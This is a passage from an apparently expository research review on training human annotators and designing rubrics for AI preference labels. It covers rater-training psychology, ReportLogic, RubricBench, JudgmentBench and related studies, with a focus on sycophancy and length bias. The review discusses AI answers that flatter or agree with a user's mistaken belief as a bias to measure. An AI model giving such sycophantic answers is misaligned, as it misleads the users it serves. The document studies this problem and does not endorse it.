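Psychologists studying job appraisal had encountered the problem of growing suspicion decades earlier. They wanted managers to rate employees more accurately, and to measure accuracy they needed to know how well an employee had really performed. One solution was to film actors doing a job from a script, as in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979), and have experts rate the films. In *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1977), 14 experts agreed closely enough for their average ratings to serve as true scores. Their median intraclass correlation was 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement.

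Early rater training concentrated on well-known errors such as leniency, which means giving scores that are too high overall, and halo, which means letting a general impression of someone affect the score for every separate quality. In rater-error training, people learn what these errors are, see how they appear in a set of ratings, and try to avoid them. Giving annotators a guideline that names sycophancy and asks them to look out for it is very similar.

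In 1980, Bernardin and Pence found that raters who had received this training showed less leniency and less halo, but their ratings were also less accurate. They had apparently learned to keep scores low and vary them from one quality to the next, without becoming better at observing performance.

In an invented example, experts rate an employee on a seven-point scale, giving 6 for punctuality, 6 for courtesy and 5 for care. An untrained rater gives 7, 6 and 6, which is wrong by 0.67 points on average. A trained rater who is wary of high, uniform scores gives 5, 3 and 4. The trained rater's scores show less leniency and less halo by the usual measures, but they are wrong by 1.67 points on average because the employee was good in all three areas.

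It is less certain how general the harm is. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* described rater training programmes as successful at reducing common rating errors, but after Bernardin and Pence's result, researchers could no longer treat fewer errors as a measure of accuracy. "Fewer errors" could also mean different things in different experiments. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) reviewed more than 20 articles from three leading journals and found that researchers defined and measured rating errors inconsistently.

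Bernardin and Buckley (1981) suspected that some of the apparent success of error training came from participants trying to please. People who have just heard a lecture on leniency know what the experimenter hopes to see. Annotators who have just read a warning about sycophancy also know what is expected, and their employer checks their work. Their labels on blatant test items could improve quickly just because they are trying to please.

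### Practice against a common standard

Bernardin and Buckley proposed a different kind of training, called frame-of-reference training. *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024) describes it as a response to the inconsistent results of error training. Trainers explain what each quality means and what good and poor performance on it look like. Trainees then rate practice cases, and the trainer tells them how their scores compare with the standard and why. The aim is for everyone to judge performance by the same standard. Trainees learn what performance deserves a particular score, such as a 6, whereas error training mostly makes them hesitant to give that score.

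The evidence for frame-of-reference training is much better. *Understanding Frame-of-Reference Training* (Woehr, 1994) found that it made ratings more accurate in an experiment with 174 participants. Woehr had also expected the shared standard to improve people's memory of what they had seen by giving them a way to organise it.

Reviewers have since pooled the experiments. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, compared four kinds of training: error training, frame-of-reference training, teaching people the qualities they will rate, and teaching them to observe behaviour. They assessed halo, leniency, rating accuracy and observation accuracy separately, because a programme can do well on halo and leniency but badly on both kinds of accuracy. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated the analysis with more than four times as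 many studies and confirmed that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy.

However, the improvement was uneven. It appeared largest for accuracy about specific behaviour and for differential accuracy, meaning how closely a rater's scores follow the real differences between the people rated. Differential accuracy is more relevant to preference labels, because an annotator choosing between two answers only has to judge the difference between them correctly.

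*The Development of Training Programs* found in an experiment that raters agreed more when their training matched the rating format they later used. An annotator who will choose between pairs should therefore probably practise on pairs rather than on single answers marked good or bad. In another experiment, Heneman compared error training and observation training with a control condition, and the results did not support his hypotheses. He tentatively concluded that raters already try hard to be accurate, so trainers should work on their skill more than their motivation. If annotators also try hard already, a sentence urging them to be vigilant will do little to improve their accuracy.

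### Practice pairs for a sycophancy rubric

The equivalent of error training is a guideline such as "beware of answers that flatter or agree with the user". An annotator can comply by marking down every agreeable answer. This reduces mistakes when the user is wrong but adds them when the user is right, as the earlier calculation of overcorrection showed.

In frame-of-reference training, annotators would choose between answers in a series of practice pairs and, after each one, read the reference choice and the reason for it. The mix of pairs is crucial because an annotator who always rejects the answer that agrees with the user would get full marks if the user were wrong in every pair, and would finish training with that habit uncorrected. If the user is right in half of the pairs, the same annotator scores 50%, and the feedback exposes the habit before it affects the data. The training would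 therefore include both versions of the camping question from the specimen rubric, one with the user wrong and one with the user right.

Li and colleagues' examples are good practice material for the subtler cases. In one, a user complains that an advisor is overreacting and asks for confirmation that a paper's introduction is clear enough for a top conference. Both answers are friendly. The first mentions strengths and recommends checking the motivation and likely objections before submitting. The second agrees that the advisor is too cautious and advises against much revision. Tone barely helps annotators choose between them, so practising on this pair directs their attention to whether the answer has grounds for its confidence. A useful companion would be a case in which the user has pasted in an introduction that really is clear, and a plain "yes" is the better answer.

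A developer who introduced such practice would still want to know which part of it worked. *Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs* included a control group that received numerical feedback on accuracy but no training lecture. A trial with annotators could similarly give one group the practice pairs and correct answers without the definition or the reasons. If that group improved as much as the others, the written rubric would be adding very little to the training.

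### How far the appraisal results carry over

In an appraisal, a rater scores one person at a time, so a general tendency to score high or low shifts everyone's score. That tendency cancels out when an annotator chooses between two answers, because taking two points off both doesn't change which one ranks higher. Leniency in the psychologists' sense therefore has no direct counterpart in preference labels, but the halo effect probably does, since an annotator who likes an answer's warmth may also judge it more accurate.

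The effect of a warning about a named feature does not cancel out when annotators compare answers, because often only one of the answers has the feature. Suppose the better answer deserves a 6 and agrees with a user who is right, while the other deserves a 5 and raises a needless objection. An annotator who has learned to take two points off for agreement scores them 4 and 5 and picks the worse answer. In this respect, an indiscriminate warning could do more harm to preference labels than a uniform drop in scores does to employee rankings.

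On the other hand, practice may help annotators less than it helps appraisers. Appraisers watch someone work and score the performance afterwards, so better recall could account for part of their improvement. Annotators can reread both answers, but they often lack knowledge of the subject, and practice on questions about boiling points won't help them judge whether an answer about drug interactions is true. Practice helped Clark's participants only a little for much the same reason.

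The standard is also harder to establish. Scripts fixed how well the actors performed, and the experts who set the true scores agreed almost completely, but most open-ended requests to a chatbot have no comparable standard. Two authors and a colleague reached an alpha of 0.67 with a rubric that the authors had written, on interactions designed for the purpose. A developer can resolve disputed cases by discussion or by imposing an answer, and annotators who practise with the resulting standard will probably agree with it. If the reference choices are biased, say towards blunt answers, the training will teach that bias to every annotator.

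## Preference experiments with and without explicit criteria

A few experiments have asked people to choose between two candidates both with and without written criteria, which is much closer to the annotator's task than labelling tweets or rating employees. The criteria changed people's choices, sometimes by a lot. The experiments are far less informative about bias, since none measured how often people chose an answer because it agreed with the user.

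### Three experts, three sets of instructions

The closest match is an experiment on "deep research" reports, the long documents that AI systems write after searching the web. Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026), in *ReportLogic*, asked experts which of two reports on the same question was more logical, allowing ties. "Logical" meant that a reader could follow the reasoning and check that the conclusions were supported. Factual accuracy and writing style were not supposed to count. The prompt asked for reports of at least 3,000 English words or 6,000 Chinese characters, so each comparison took a lot of reading.

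Zhao and colleagues drew 200 pairs at random and had three trained experts judge them under three conditions:

- *No rubric.* The experts made one overall choice without guidance.
- *General rubric.* They had fixed definitions of eight qualities, such as internal consistency, sufficient evidence, and an explanation of why the evidence supports the conclusion.
- *Context-aware rubric.* For each quality, they had a question about these two reports in particular, a good and a bad example, and a hint about where to look.

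In a sample entry about a carbon tax, the criterion is which report gives more specific evidence that the tax reduces emissions and explains how the evidence supports that claim. The good example cites data from particular countries and explains how the tax changes firms' incentives, while the bad one only asserts that the tax works. The format is similar to the specimen rubric for sycophancy, but a language model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, wrote new entries for every pair.

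| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 70.1% | 0.37 |
| General rubric | 78.7% | 0.67 |
| Context-aware rubric | 81.7% | 0.71 |

Most of the gain came with the definitions, and the tailored questions and examples added only three percentage points. In the labelling experiments, by contrast, short definitions of hate speech did not improve agreement, but examples seemed to help. The annotators may explain part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues recruited people with at least a master's degree in fields such as linguistics or philosophy, and paid them about $28 per pair. They probably needed less help than crowdworkers would to apply a definition of "sufficient evidence".

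The procedure may explain more of it. With either rubric, the experts recorded a verdict on each of the eight qualities as well as an overall choice, while without a rubric they recorded only the overall choice. An expert who has just marked report B as better on six of the eight qualities will find it awkward to choose A. So the experiment can't separate the effect of the written criteria from the effect of having to apply them one at a time. A guideline that annotators read in advance and then apply from memory could have much less effect.

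### How much the experts' agreement improved

Kappa nearly doubled between the first two conditions, but the experts gave the same label only 8.6 percentage points more often. The discrepancy comes from the chance correction. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the agreement expected by chance:

$$P_e = \frac{P_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa}$$

This comes to about 53% without a rubric and 36% with the general one. With three possible labels, the lowest possible value is 33%, so experts with the general rubric must have used "A", "B" and "tie" in fairly similar proportions. Without a rubric, their labels were much more lopsided. If they had stayed that lopsided, the same 78.7% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.55 instead of 0.67. The rubric evidently changed how the experts used the three labels, perhaps by changing how readily they called a tie, but the rise in kappa makes the improvement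 in agreement look bigger than it was. (The calculation is approximate. With three experts and 200 pairs, every agreement rate should be a multiple of 1/600, and none of the published rates is, so they may leave out some labels or average over subsets.)

The baseline agreement rate looks typical. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared 5,651 pairs of deep research reports and agreed 71.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.43, though their instructions may have differed from those used for the baseline.

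If we treat the three conditions as separate random samples of pairs, the gain from the general rubric is about 2.7 standard errors, which is fairly convincing. The further gain from the tailored questions and examples is only about one standard error. Agreement also rose on seven of the eight qualities and stayed the same on the other, which makes a small real gain more plausible, but these eight results are not independent because the same people judged all the qualities on the same reports.

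That calculation accounts for chance in which pairs were sampled, but not in which experts judged them, and there were only three experts. Suppose two of them agreed with each other 80% of the time in both conditions, and the third agreed with each of them 65% of the time without a rubric and 78% with one. Average agreement would rise from 70% to 78.7%, so a change in one expert's judgments could account for the whole improvement. The same three experts also seem to have judged all 200 pairs under every condition. Zhao and colleagues don't give the order, but if the condition without a rubric came first, some of the later agreement may have come from reading the reports again.

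Agreement was lowest on internal consistency, where kappa was 0.35 with the general rubric and 0.42 with the tailored one, compared with at least 0.64 for every other quality. One of the paper's examples suggests that contradictions can be hard to find, even though they sound like the most objective fault on the list. A report on Chinese society divides households into nine classes and gives each a plausible share, but the shares add up to more than 100%. To catch this, the reader has to collect numbers from several paragraphs and add them up. With a definition, annotators know that such a fault counts against the report, but they still have to find it. Subtle sycophancy poses much the same problem. Kappa for internal consistency would also be lower if most pairs had no contradiction in either report, because chance agreement would be high.

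### Agreement with whom?

All these figures measure agreement. For the human comparison, Zhao and colleagues report no test of validity, such as checking the experts' choices against an independent judgement of which report was more logical.

The tailored rubrics could have favored one report, because the model that wrote them had read both. If it found a gap in report B's evidence, it could build the question and the examples around that gap, and all three experts would then look at the same weakness. They would agree more often, even if the gap mattered no more than some flaw in report A that the rubric had missed. Before using a rubric, the experts checked that its question fitted the intended quality and that the examples and hints were usable. These checks would catch a badly written rubric, but they probably wouldn't reveal that a rubric favored one report.

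The experiment had three annotators, which is enough to show that a rubric and a structured procedure can help a small, well-paid team agree more on a hard comparison, but not how a workforce of several hundred would respond. The experiment also has little to do with sycophancy, because the prompts were open research questions on which the user rarely had a belief to flatter.

### Teaching people a rule in a driving game

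When an experiment has a known scoring system, researchers can check each choice against the rule they asked people to follow. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) used a simple game in which a delivery van moves around a grid. A move usually loses 1 point, or 2 on brick, and a coin adds 1. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and ends the game, while hitting a sheep loses 50 and also ends it. Participants learned these values by playing, then compared pairs of short paths, usually three moves long.

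People can judge a short path by two rival rules. One is the score so far, which researchers call partial return. The other is regret, which measures how far the path falls short of the best possible play:

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{score so far} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where $V^*$ is the highest score the van could still earn from a given position. Suppose the van starts five moves from the destination on plain road. Path A wanders off to collect a coin, scores −2 and finishes six moves away. Path B drives straight ahead, scores −3 and finishes two moves away. The score so far favours A. But the best final total is 43 from A and 46 from B (the last move costs nothing), so A has a regret of 3 and B has none. In this version of the game, nothing is left to chance.

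Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't want to change what participants valued, since everyone had learned the same points. They wanted to change how people turned those values into a choice, because a reward model trained on the assumption that people use one rule can go wrong if they use the other. They tried three interventions and compared each with a control group:

- *Showing the numbers.* Each path appeared with its score so far or its regret, but participants were free to ignore the figure.
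- *Training.* Participants learned to calculate the relevant quantity, saw a detailed example, and practised on pairs with feedback. They also learned how not to choose, with a warning against using the rival rule.
- *Rewording the question.* Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", participants read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table gives the share of choices that matched the target rule.

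| Intervention | Target rule | People (treated / control) | Control | Treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Score so far | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Score so far | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Score so far | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
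| Rewording the question | Score so far | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing participants the numbers had a large effect under both rules, even though nobody told them to use the numbers. The equivalent for preference labels would be a note beside each answer on how accurate it is, but developers rarely have such notes. Similarly, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat the intervention as a proof of concept because nobody knows the true scores in real projects.

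Of the interventions here, training is the closest to a full rubric with practice. It raised use of the score so far by about 22 points and use of regret by about 7. Control participants already chose by regret about 70% of the time, so its use had less room to rise. The two groups also answered different questions. Trained participants answered one that named their rule, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", while control participants said which path they preferred. In Röttger's terms, the trained participants had a prescriptive task and the control participants had a descriptive one.

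Participants followed the score-so-far rule without fully believing in it. When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, they averaged 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.3 for people trained in regret. Yet both groups followed their rule in about 75% of choices. This is encouraging for priority rules, because an annotator who likes warm answers may still be able to put accuracy first when told to, at least when it is clear what the rule requires. However, following a rule about points in a game may be easier than overriding a liking for a friendly answer.

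### Where the training and the wording failed

In a follow-up, participants learned a rule in the driving game and then judged paths in a space game with different scenery and scores. People trained to judge by the score so far kept using that rule in the space game, where it matched 86% of their choices. People trained to judge by regret used it no more often than the control group.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue explains the failure. To use regret, people have to work out the best route from where each path ends, and these participants had just learned the rules of two games. Those trained to use regret found it harder to stay focused than those trained to use the score so far (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale of difficulty) and rated their own skill lower (4.6 against 6.0). They also agreed with their rule more, averaging 6.6 against 4.8, so reluctance doesn't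 explain the failure. Annotators may likewise find "choose the more accurate answer" easy to accept but laborious to apply once the subject changes from cooking to tax law.

Rewording the question alone had weak and unpredictable effects. The question about immediate outcomes moved choices about 10 points towards the score so far. The question about decision-making moved them slightly away from regret, although a measure based on how probable the regret rule made the choices improved very slightly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then added tunnels that sent the van to random places, which separates regret from a third rule based on how much a path changes the van's expected total. A question written to encourage the third rule ("Which path do you prefer to start with?") raised the match with that rule only from 67.8% to 69.4%. By the probability measure, the same question shifted choices significantly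 towards regret, which it wasn't meant to encourage. The question about decision-making lowered the match with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers had chosen the main game's wordings carefully, by ranked voting among themselves. A guideline writer who changes "Which answer is better?" to "Which answer is more honest?" may be similarly surprised by the results, so a small pilot would probably be worthwhile.

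The samples of people are again small. Ten people making 50 choices each give 500 choices, but if each person's choices correlate at 0.1, as in the earlier sample-size example, those 500 carry only about as much information as 85 independent choices. The gain from training people in the score so far would then still be about three standard errors, but the gain from training them in regret would be about one, and the gain from the question about immediate outcomes a little over one. The published significance tests compared individual choices without allowing for this correlation, so they probably overstate the certainty of the smaller effects.

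Exclusions are another problem. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed people who did badly on a comprehension survey or who preferred a path that hit a sheep to one that didn't. This removed 33 of 60 people in the wording experiment. In the training experiment, it removed 9 of 19 in both the control and score-so-far groups, but only 1 of 11 in the regret group. The remaining groups may therefore differ in ways that random assignment would otherwise have prevented. A project that can't discard half its annotators should expect weaker results.

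### Labels that follow the rule can still train badly

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained reward functions on the choices and checked whether the van then drove well. Teaching people to choose by regret led to near-optimal driving more often. Teaching them to choose by the score so far led to poor driving, even though that group's labels had changed the most.

The likely reason is that randomly selecting paths produced too few pairs comparing a path that ends early with one that continues. Without such pairs, score-so-far labels don't determine whether the learned reward function should add or subtract a constant at every step. When the researchers added 50 artificial pairs in which one path reached the destination early, the learned functions improved, which supports this explanation. The labeling rule and the set of pairs have to suit each other, so the earlier result doesn't show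 that the score-so-far labels were bad.

A sycophancy rubric would have a similar problem if a project's response pairs almost never contrasted an agreeable falsehood with an accurate correction. Even if annotators applied the rubric perfectly, the reward model would learn very little about sycophancy, because the rubric would rarely determine which response they chose.

### Telling annotators who is asking

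Annotators also disagree because they imagine different users. If someone asks whether coffee is good for them, the better answer depends on whether they have high blood pressure. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang et al., 2024) tested whether supplying such details changes people's choices. It used language models to generate the context as follow-up questions and answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes".

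Each person recruited on Prolific judged two answers to one query in one of three randomly assigned settings. In the first, neither the models nor the judges had any context; in the second, only the judges had it; and in the third, both did. Three people judged each of 100 examples for each of three model pairs in each setting, for a total of 2,700 ratings across the three settings.

Context raised agreement among people by about 3 to 5 percentage points, and some of these increases were statistically significant. This fits with *Diverging Preferences*, which found that an ambiguous request played a part in only about a fifth of the disputes in existing data. Context can't settle disputes over length, formatting or taste unless the follow-up questions cover them.

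Context also changed the reasons judges gave. Human and model judges mentioned surface qualities such as style less often, by 5 to 7 percentage points, and mentioned qualities such as relevance more often. In some comparisons, context changed which model won. A new winner is stronger evidence of changed judgement than higher agreement is, but only if the judges saw the same answers with and without context. When the models also had the context, they wrote different answers, so a new winner may have written better ones.

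As in *ReportLogic*, the intervention added a task as well as text. Judges with context first had to mark whether each answer satisfied each follow-up detail. Queries averaged about nine details, so these judges made roughly 19 small judgements before the overall choice. Judges without context went straight to that choice. The extra work could have made the judges with context read more carefully, and because they had just counted which answer met more requirements, they would probably mention requirements when explaining their choice.

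Giving annotators context about the user could increase sycophancy, though Malaviya and colleagues didn't test this. A good answer should take into account facts such as a medical condition or a travel budget. But if the context includes the user's belief that coffee cures high blood pressure, an annotator who checks whether each answer suits the user might prefer the one that flatters that belief. A guideline that supplies user context would need to separate the user's needs, which an answer should serve, from the user's beliefs, which it may have to correct.

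### Following a bad rubric

People may also apply a rubric faithfully when it is wrong. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of this and, unlike *ReportLogic*, measured accuracy against existing labels of which answer was better. The benchmark uses difficult pairs. In many of them, the losing answer is superficially attractive because it is at least 1.5 times as long as the winner, has neater formatting or sounds more confident, for example.

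People wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no questions for each prompt without seeing the answers, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to a favourite. Gemini, Google's language model, wrote a second set of rubrics. Two annotators with experience evaluating language models then used each kind of rubric to choose between answers in 100 randomly selected pairs.

They picked the better answer 92% of the time with the human-written rubrics but only 61% of the time with Gemini's, where guessing would give 50%. In one case from the benchmark, the right response was to refuse the request. The human-written rubric had a criterion for refusing, but the model-written rubric had one for supplying the requested details, so it favoured the worse answer.

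A difference of 31 points on 100 pairs is far too large to be chance, though there were only two annotators, and they judged the same pairs under both rubrics. The result also matters for cost, because writing a rubric by hand for every prompt is expensive, and several systems, including the 2024 checklist method TICK, have a model write the criteria instead. The human result is a good reason to check generated criteria before giving them to annotators.

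But the study had no group without a rubric, so it can't show that the good rubrics helped. If annotators would have been right 90% of the time on their own, the human-written rubrics added almost nothing and Gemini's made accuracy much worse. If they would have been right 60% of the time, the human-written rubrics improved accuracy a lot and Gemini's made no difference. The benchmark's deliberately misleading pairs make the first possibility less likely, but can't rule it out without a control group.

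### The trial still missing

No published trial appears to have separately varied a rubric's definition, worked examples and priority rule for people choosing between model answers. Nor does any appear to have measured annotators' preference for sycophantic or longer answers with and without a rubric. The search was limited, so such a trial may exist. Of the obvious candidates, *ReportLogic* varied the criteria but measured agreement rather than these preferences, *RubricBench* measured accuracy but gave everyone a rubric, and the driving game had no text, so it could not test for either preference.

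Length would be the easier bias to study, and existing data might give a first answer. The experts in *ReportLogic* judged the same 200 pairs under all three conditions, so anyone with their labels could count how often they chose the longer report in each. If about a fifth of the pairs were ties, the remaining 160 would be enough to detect only a large change, of perhaps 15 percentage points. Even if the experts chose the longer report less often, that wouldn't prove their judgment had improved, because a longer report may be better argued. The pairs would need controlled lengths, as in *JudgmentBench* (2026), which reversed which output was longer. Under one assumption, that study associated about 66% of people's above-chance preference for better outputs with length.

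For sycophancy, researchers would have to build the pairs from scratch and then run a trial like the eight-version one described earlier. That trial would need 56 annotators, more than took part in the rubric comparisons in *ReportLogic* and *RubricBench* combined, but fewer than Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recruited to test only the effect of showing people a number.

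## Scoring by rubric compared with choosing between two answers

In *ReportLogic* and *RubricBench*, experts used criteria to help them choose between two answers. A developer can instead have annotators score each answer against the rubric and treat the one with the higher total as preferred. An annotator who likes long or warm answers then has no direct way to pick one, but the total leaves out anything the annotator noticed that the rubric doesn't score.

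### From points to a ranking

*JudgmentBench* compared the two methods on legal work. Its rubrics award points for things a good answer should contain and subtract points for faults such as invented facts. The total is a weighted sum like the one shown earlier, except that every instance of a fault lowers it.

A rubric for the pasta question might give one point each for saying that water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, that pasta needs longer, and that the cook should taste it. One answer covers all three in a sentence. Another also explains the role of air pressure and estimates the extra cooking time. Both score 3, so the scores don't favor either answer, although most people would prefer one. Yes-or-no criteria don't measure how well an answer meets them, and this rubric has no criterion for the explanation. The total also doesn't show which criteria an answer met, so two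 answers with 2 points each may have different weaknesses.

Annotators may not judge each rubric criterion independently. Through the halo effect, a favourable impression of an answer can raise its score on every item, so the total counts that impression several times.

### Lawyers who scored and lawyers who chose

*JudgmentBench* recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience and used 30 tasks typical of large law firms, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", following instructions that specified the analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance of each. The intended order of quality served as the answer key. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with a rubric that legal experts had written for it, or chose the better answer in each of the three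 pairs, without ties.

| Measure | Choosing | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The first row measures individual comparisons, where guessing would give 50% and tied scores count as half. For the second row, the researchers pooled all the lawyers' judgements on a task, ranked the three levels, and compared that ranking with the intended one. A perfect ranking gets a correlation of 1, a ranking with two adjacent levels swapped gets 0.5, and random rankings average 0.

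Choices that are right only two-thirds of the time can still give a correlation above 0.9 because they are pooled. Each pair of levels had an average of 17 choices per task. If each choice were independently right 66.9% of the time, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. The observed pooled choices put a given pair of levels in the intended order on 83% to 97% of tasks, compared with only 53% to 60% for pooled scores. More scorers would reduce the random error in the pooled scores, but would not help if the rubric itself gave a different order.

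The difference in time is even larger for preference labels, because an annotator has to score two answers to get a label from a rubric but can produce one directly with a single choice. At the median times, a label takes about 9.5 minutes with a rubric and 1.9 minutes with a direct choice.

### Why the scores separated the answers so poorly

When the researchers compared answers from different levels on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. For example, the excellent answer got more points than the intermediate one in 14.1% of comparisons, the same number in 75.4%, and fewer in 10.5%.

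A rough calculation suggests that total rubric scores only weakly separate the excellent answer from the intermediate one. Suppose a rubric has 12 criteria worth one point each, close to the average of 13 in these tasks, and the results on different criteria are independent. The excellent answer would lead by 12 × (0.141 − 0.105), or about 0.43 points on average. The difference between the two totals would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so the excellent answer would score higher only about 60% of the time, counting ties as half. That percentage would be lower if a halo effect made the results on different criteria rise and fall together.

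The lawyers' totals were spread widely across the available range, so the problem wasn't that nearly every answer got full marks. Deductions also explained little. With deductions removed, the pooled scores put excellent above intermediate on 63% of tasks, up from 57%.

The rubrics may have measured something other than what the researchers varied. In a sample of five rubrics, 67 of 84 items matched one of the six qualities in Claude's instructions, but most of those items were about completeness. An answer can mention every required point and still handle the ambiguities badly. A rubric with more items on judgement and nuance might have done better, so the result may not apply to scoring in general.

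### Reversing which answer is longer

The answer key has a serious weakness. In 99.3% of the pairs, the higher-level answer was also the longer one, so always choosing the longer answer would have matched the intended order far better than the lawyers did with either method.

The choice model described earlier could estimate only the sum of the weights on quality and length, because the better answer was also longer in almost every pair. To separate the two weights, the researchers kept each excellent answer and had Claude rewrite the weaker one to be longer than it by the original margin. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version would have about 1,400. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of these pairs, each matched to a pair they had judged before. They chose the excellent answer in 43.7% of the new pairs, compared with 70.3% of the original ones.

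The researchers interpreted the drop with a simple model:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

*L* is the advantage associated with being longer, and *Q* is the advantage from everything else. If reversing the lengths changes only the sign of *L*, then *L* is half the drop, or 13.3 percentage points, and *Q* is 7.0. Length therefore accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. The 95% interval for that share is wide, from about 44% to 94%. The logistic choice model gives nearly the same answer, with weights of about 0.30 on the quality level and 0.56 on being longer.

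### A real advantage or a length bias

The 66% does not measure bias directly, because the longer answers may also have had better content. More thorough legal analysis usually takes more words, so lawyers who preferred the longer answer in the original pairs may have been recognising better work. A weaker answer rewritten from 600 words to 1,400 could also have gained useful analysis, and a lawyer who switched to it could have been right. If so, choosing between answers has an advantage over scoring them, because lawyers can respond to qualities that the rubrics omit.

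Alternatively, the lawyers may have used length as a shortcut, since two minutes is not long to compare two legal memos. When choosing between answers, the least experienced lawyers matched the intended order most often (74.6% for those with up to three years of experience), and the most experienced matched it least often (55.7% for those with 20 years or more). This would fit with senior lawyers being less influenced by length, although there were only three lawyers in the first group and seven in the second. If this reading is right, the rubric scores looked worse partly because length itself did not count towards them.

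The lawyers may have noticed only which answer was longer, or they may have been responding to something else, and the other data do not show which. Slower choices matched the intended order more often than faster ones (70.8% and 64.9%), which is some evidence against a hasty shortcut. The size of the length gap made no clear difference.

Under the model, lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57.0% of the time if the lengths were balanced. This is only about three points above the 54.2% for scoring, so most of the measured advantage could disappear. But the comparison is not quite fair, because nobody used the rubrics to score the rewritten answers, and those scores might also have favoured the longer versions. Even if length did not bias the rubric scores, scores that match the intended order 54% of the time are not much use as preference labels.

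The next step is to score the rewritten answers with the rubrics. If their totals rose along with the lawyers' preference for them, the extra words probably included content that the rubrics reward. If only the preference rose, length bias would be more likely, though the new text might also have merits that no criterion covers. An expert would still have to read both answers closely to decide between those two explanations.

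### Language models on the same task

The researchers also had eight language models use both methods, and all eight matched the intended order more often when choosing than when scoring. GPT-5.4 matched it 59.9% of the time when choosing and 42.7% when scoring, and Claude Opus 4.8 matched it 89.0% and 46.5% of the time. A preference for longer answers would also produce the 89.0% figure, so it is not good evidence of legal judgement.

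GPT-5.4's scores also show a problem with deductions. The average positive points it gave rose from 9.4 for intermediate answers to 10.3 for excellent ones, but its average deductions rose from 1.9 to 3.0, so the net score fell slightly, from 7.5 to 7.3. Without deductions, its pooled scores put excellent above intermediate on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. A likely reason for the higher deductions is that a longer answer gives a grader more places to find fault, and the rubrics deduct points for every instance. A developer trying to remove a preference for long answers could accidentally create a preference for short ones this way.

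### Counting facts in summaries

Evidence from news summaries separates the effect of splitting a judgement into small parts from the effect of changing the standard, which *JudgmentBench* could not do. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) split a reference summary of each article into single facts, such as "Oscar is Brazilian" for a report on a football match. Crowdworkers then marked whether each fact appeared in a model's summary. For comparison, workers from the same pool gave summaries one overall score from 1 to 5 under three different instructions, rather than choosing between two summaries.

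| What annotators judged | Krippendorff's alpha | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, without seeing the article | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| How well the summary covers the article's key points | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Similarity in content to the reference summary | 0.27 | −0.55 |
| Facts present, no length penalty | 0.76 | about 0.76 |
| Facts present, with a length penalty | 0.76 | −0.30 |

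The correlations are between the average scores of 12 summarising systems and the average length of their summaries. The figure for facts without a penalty is calculated from the systems' published averages and covers more articles than the other rows.

Counting facts greatly improved agreement. The fairest comparison is with the third row, because both methods used the same reference summary. Alpha was 0.76 for single facts and 0.27 for an overall rating. But counting alone did not stop length from affecting the scores. A longer summary has room for more facts, so systems that wrote more tended to score higher.

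The penalty removed that tendency. It multiplies the score of any summary longer than the reference by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1 - |s|/|r|}{\alpha}\right)$$

where |*s*| and |*r*| are the lengths of the summary and the reference, and α is a constant (not Krippendorff's alpha). With α = 2, the value for these articles, a summary 50% longer than the reference loses about 22% of its score. Liu and colleagues chose α to remove the correlation between score and length among individual summaries, so the low correlation in the last row was a goal of the design and not an independent discovery about checklists.

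The third row also shows that annotators can stop favouring longer summaries even without a checklist. They gave each summary a single rating, but compared it with a reference that was shorter than any system's typical summary. A clear standard changed which summaries they favoured, but they agreed with one another no more than before.

Without such a standard, annotators seem to have relied heavily on general taste. Across systems, ratings of how well summaries covered the article had a correlation of 0.93 with ratings from annotators who had not seen the article. Four annotators did both tasks, and their own ratings without the article predicted their later ratings better (0.40) than other people's ratings with the article did (0.19). The sample is small, but it suggests that when instructions are open, people may answer a question about a specific quality by reporting what they generally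 like.

The researchers wrote all the facts for each article from a single reference summary, so an important point missing from that summary earned no credit, no matter how many annotators would have valued it.

### What education researchers found

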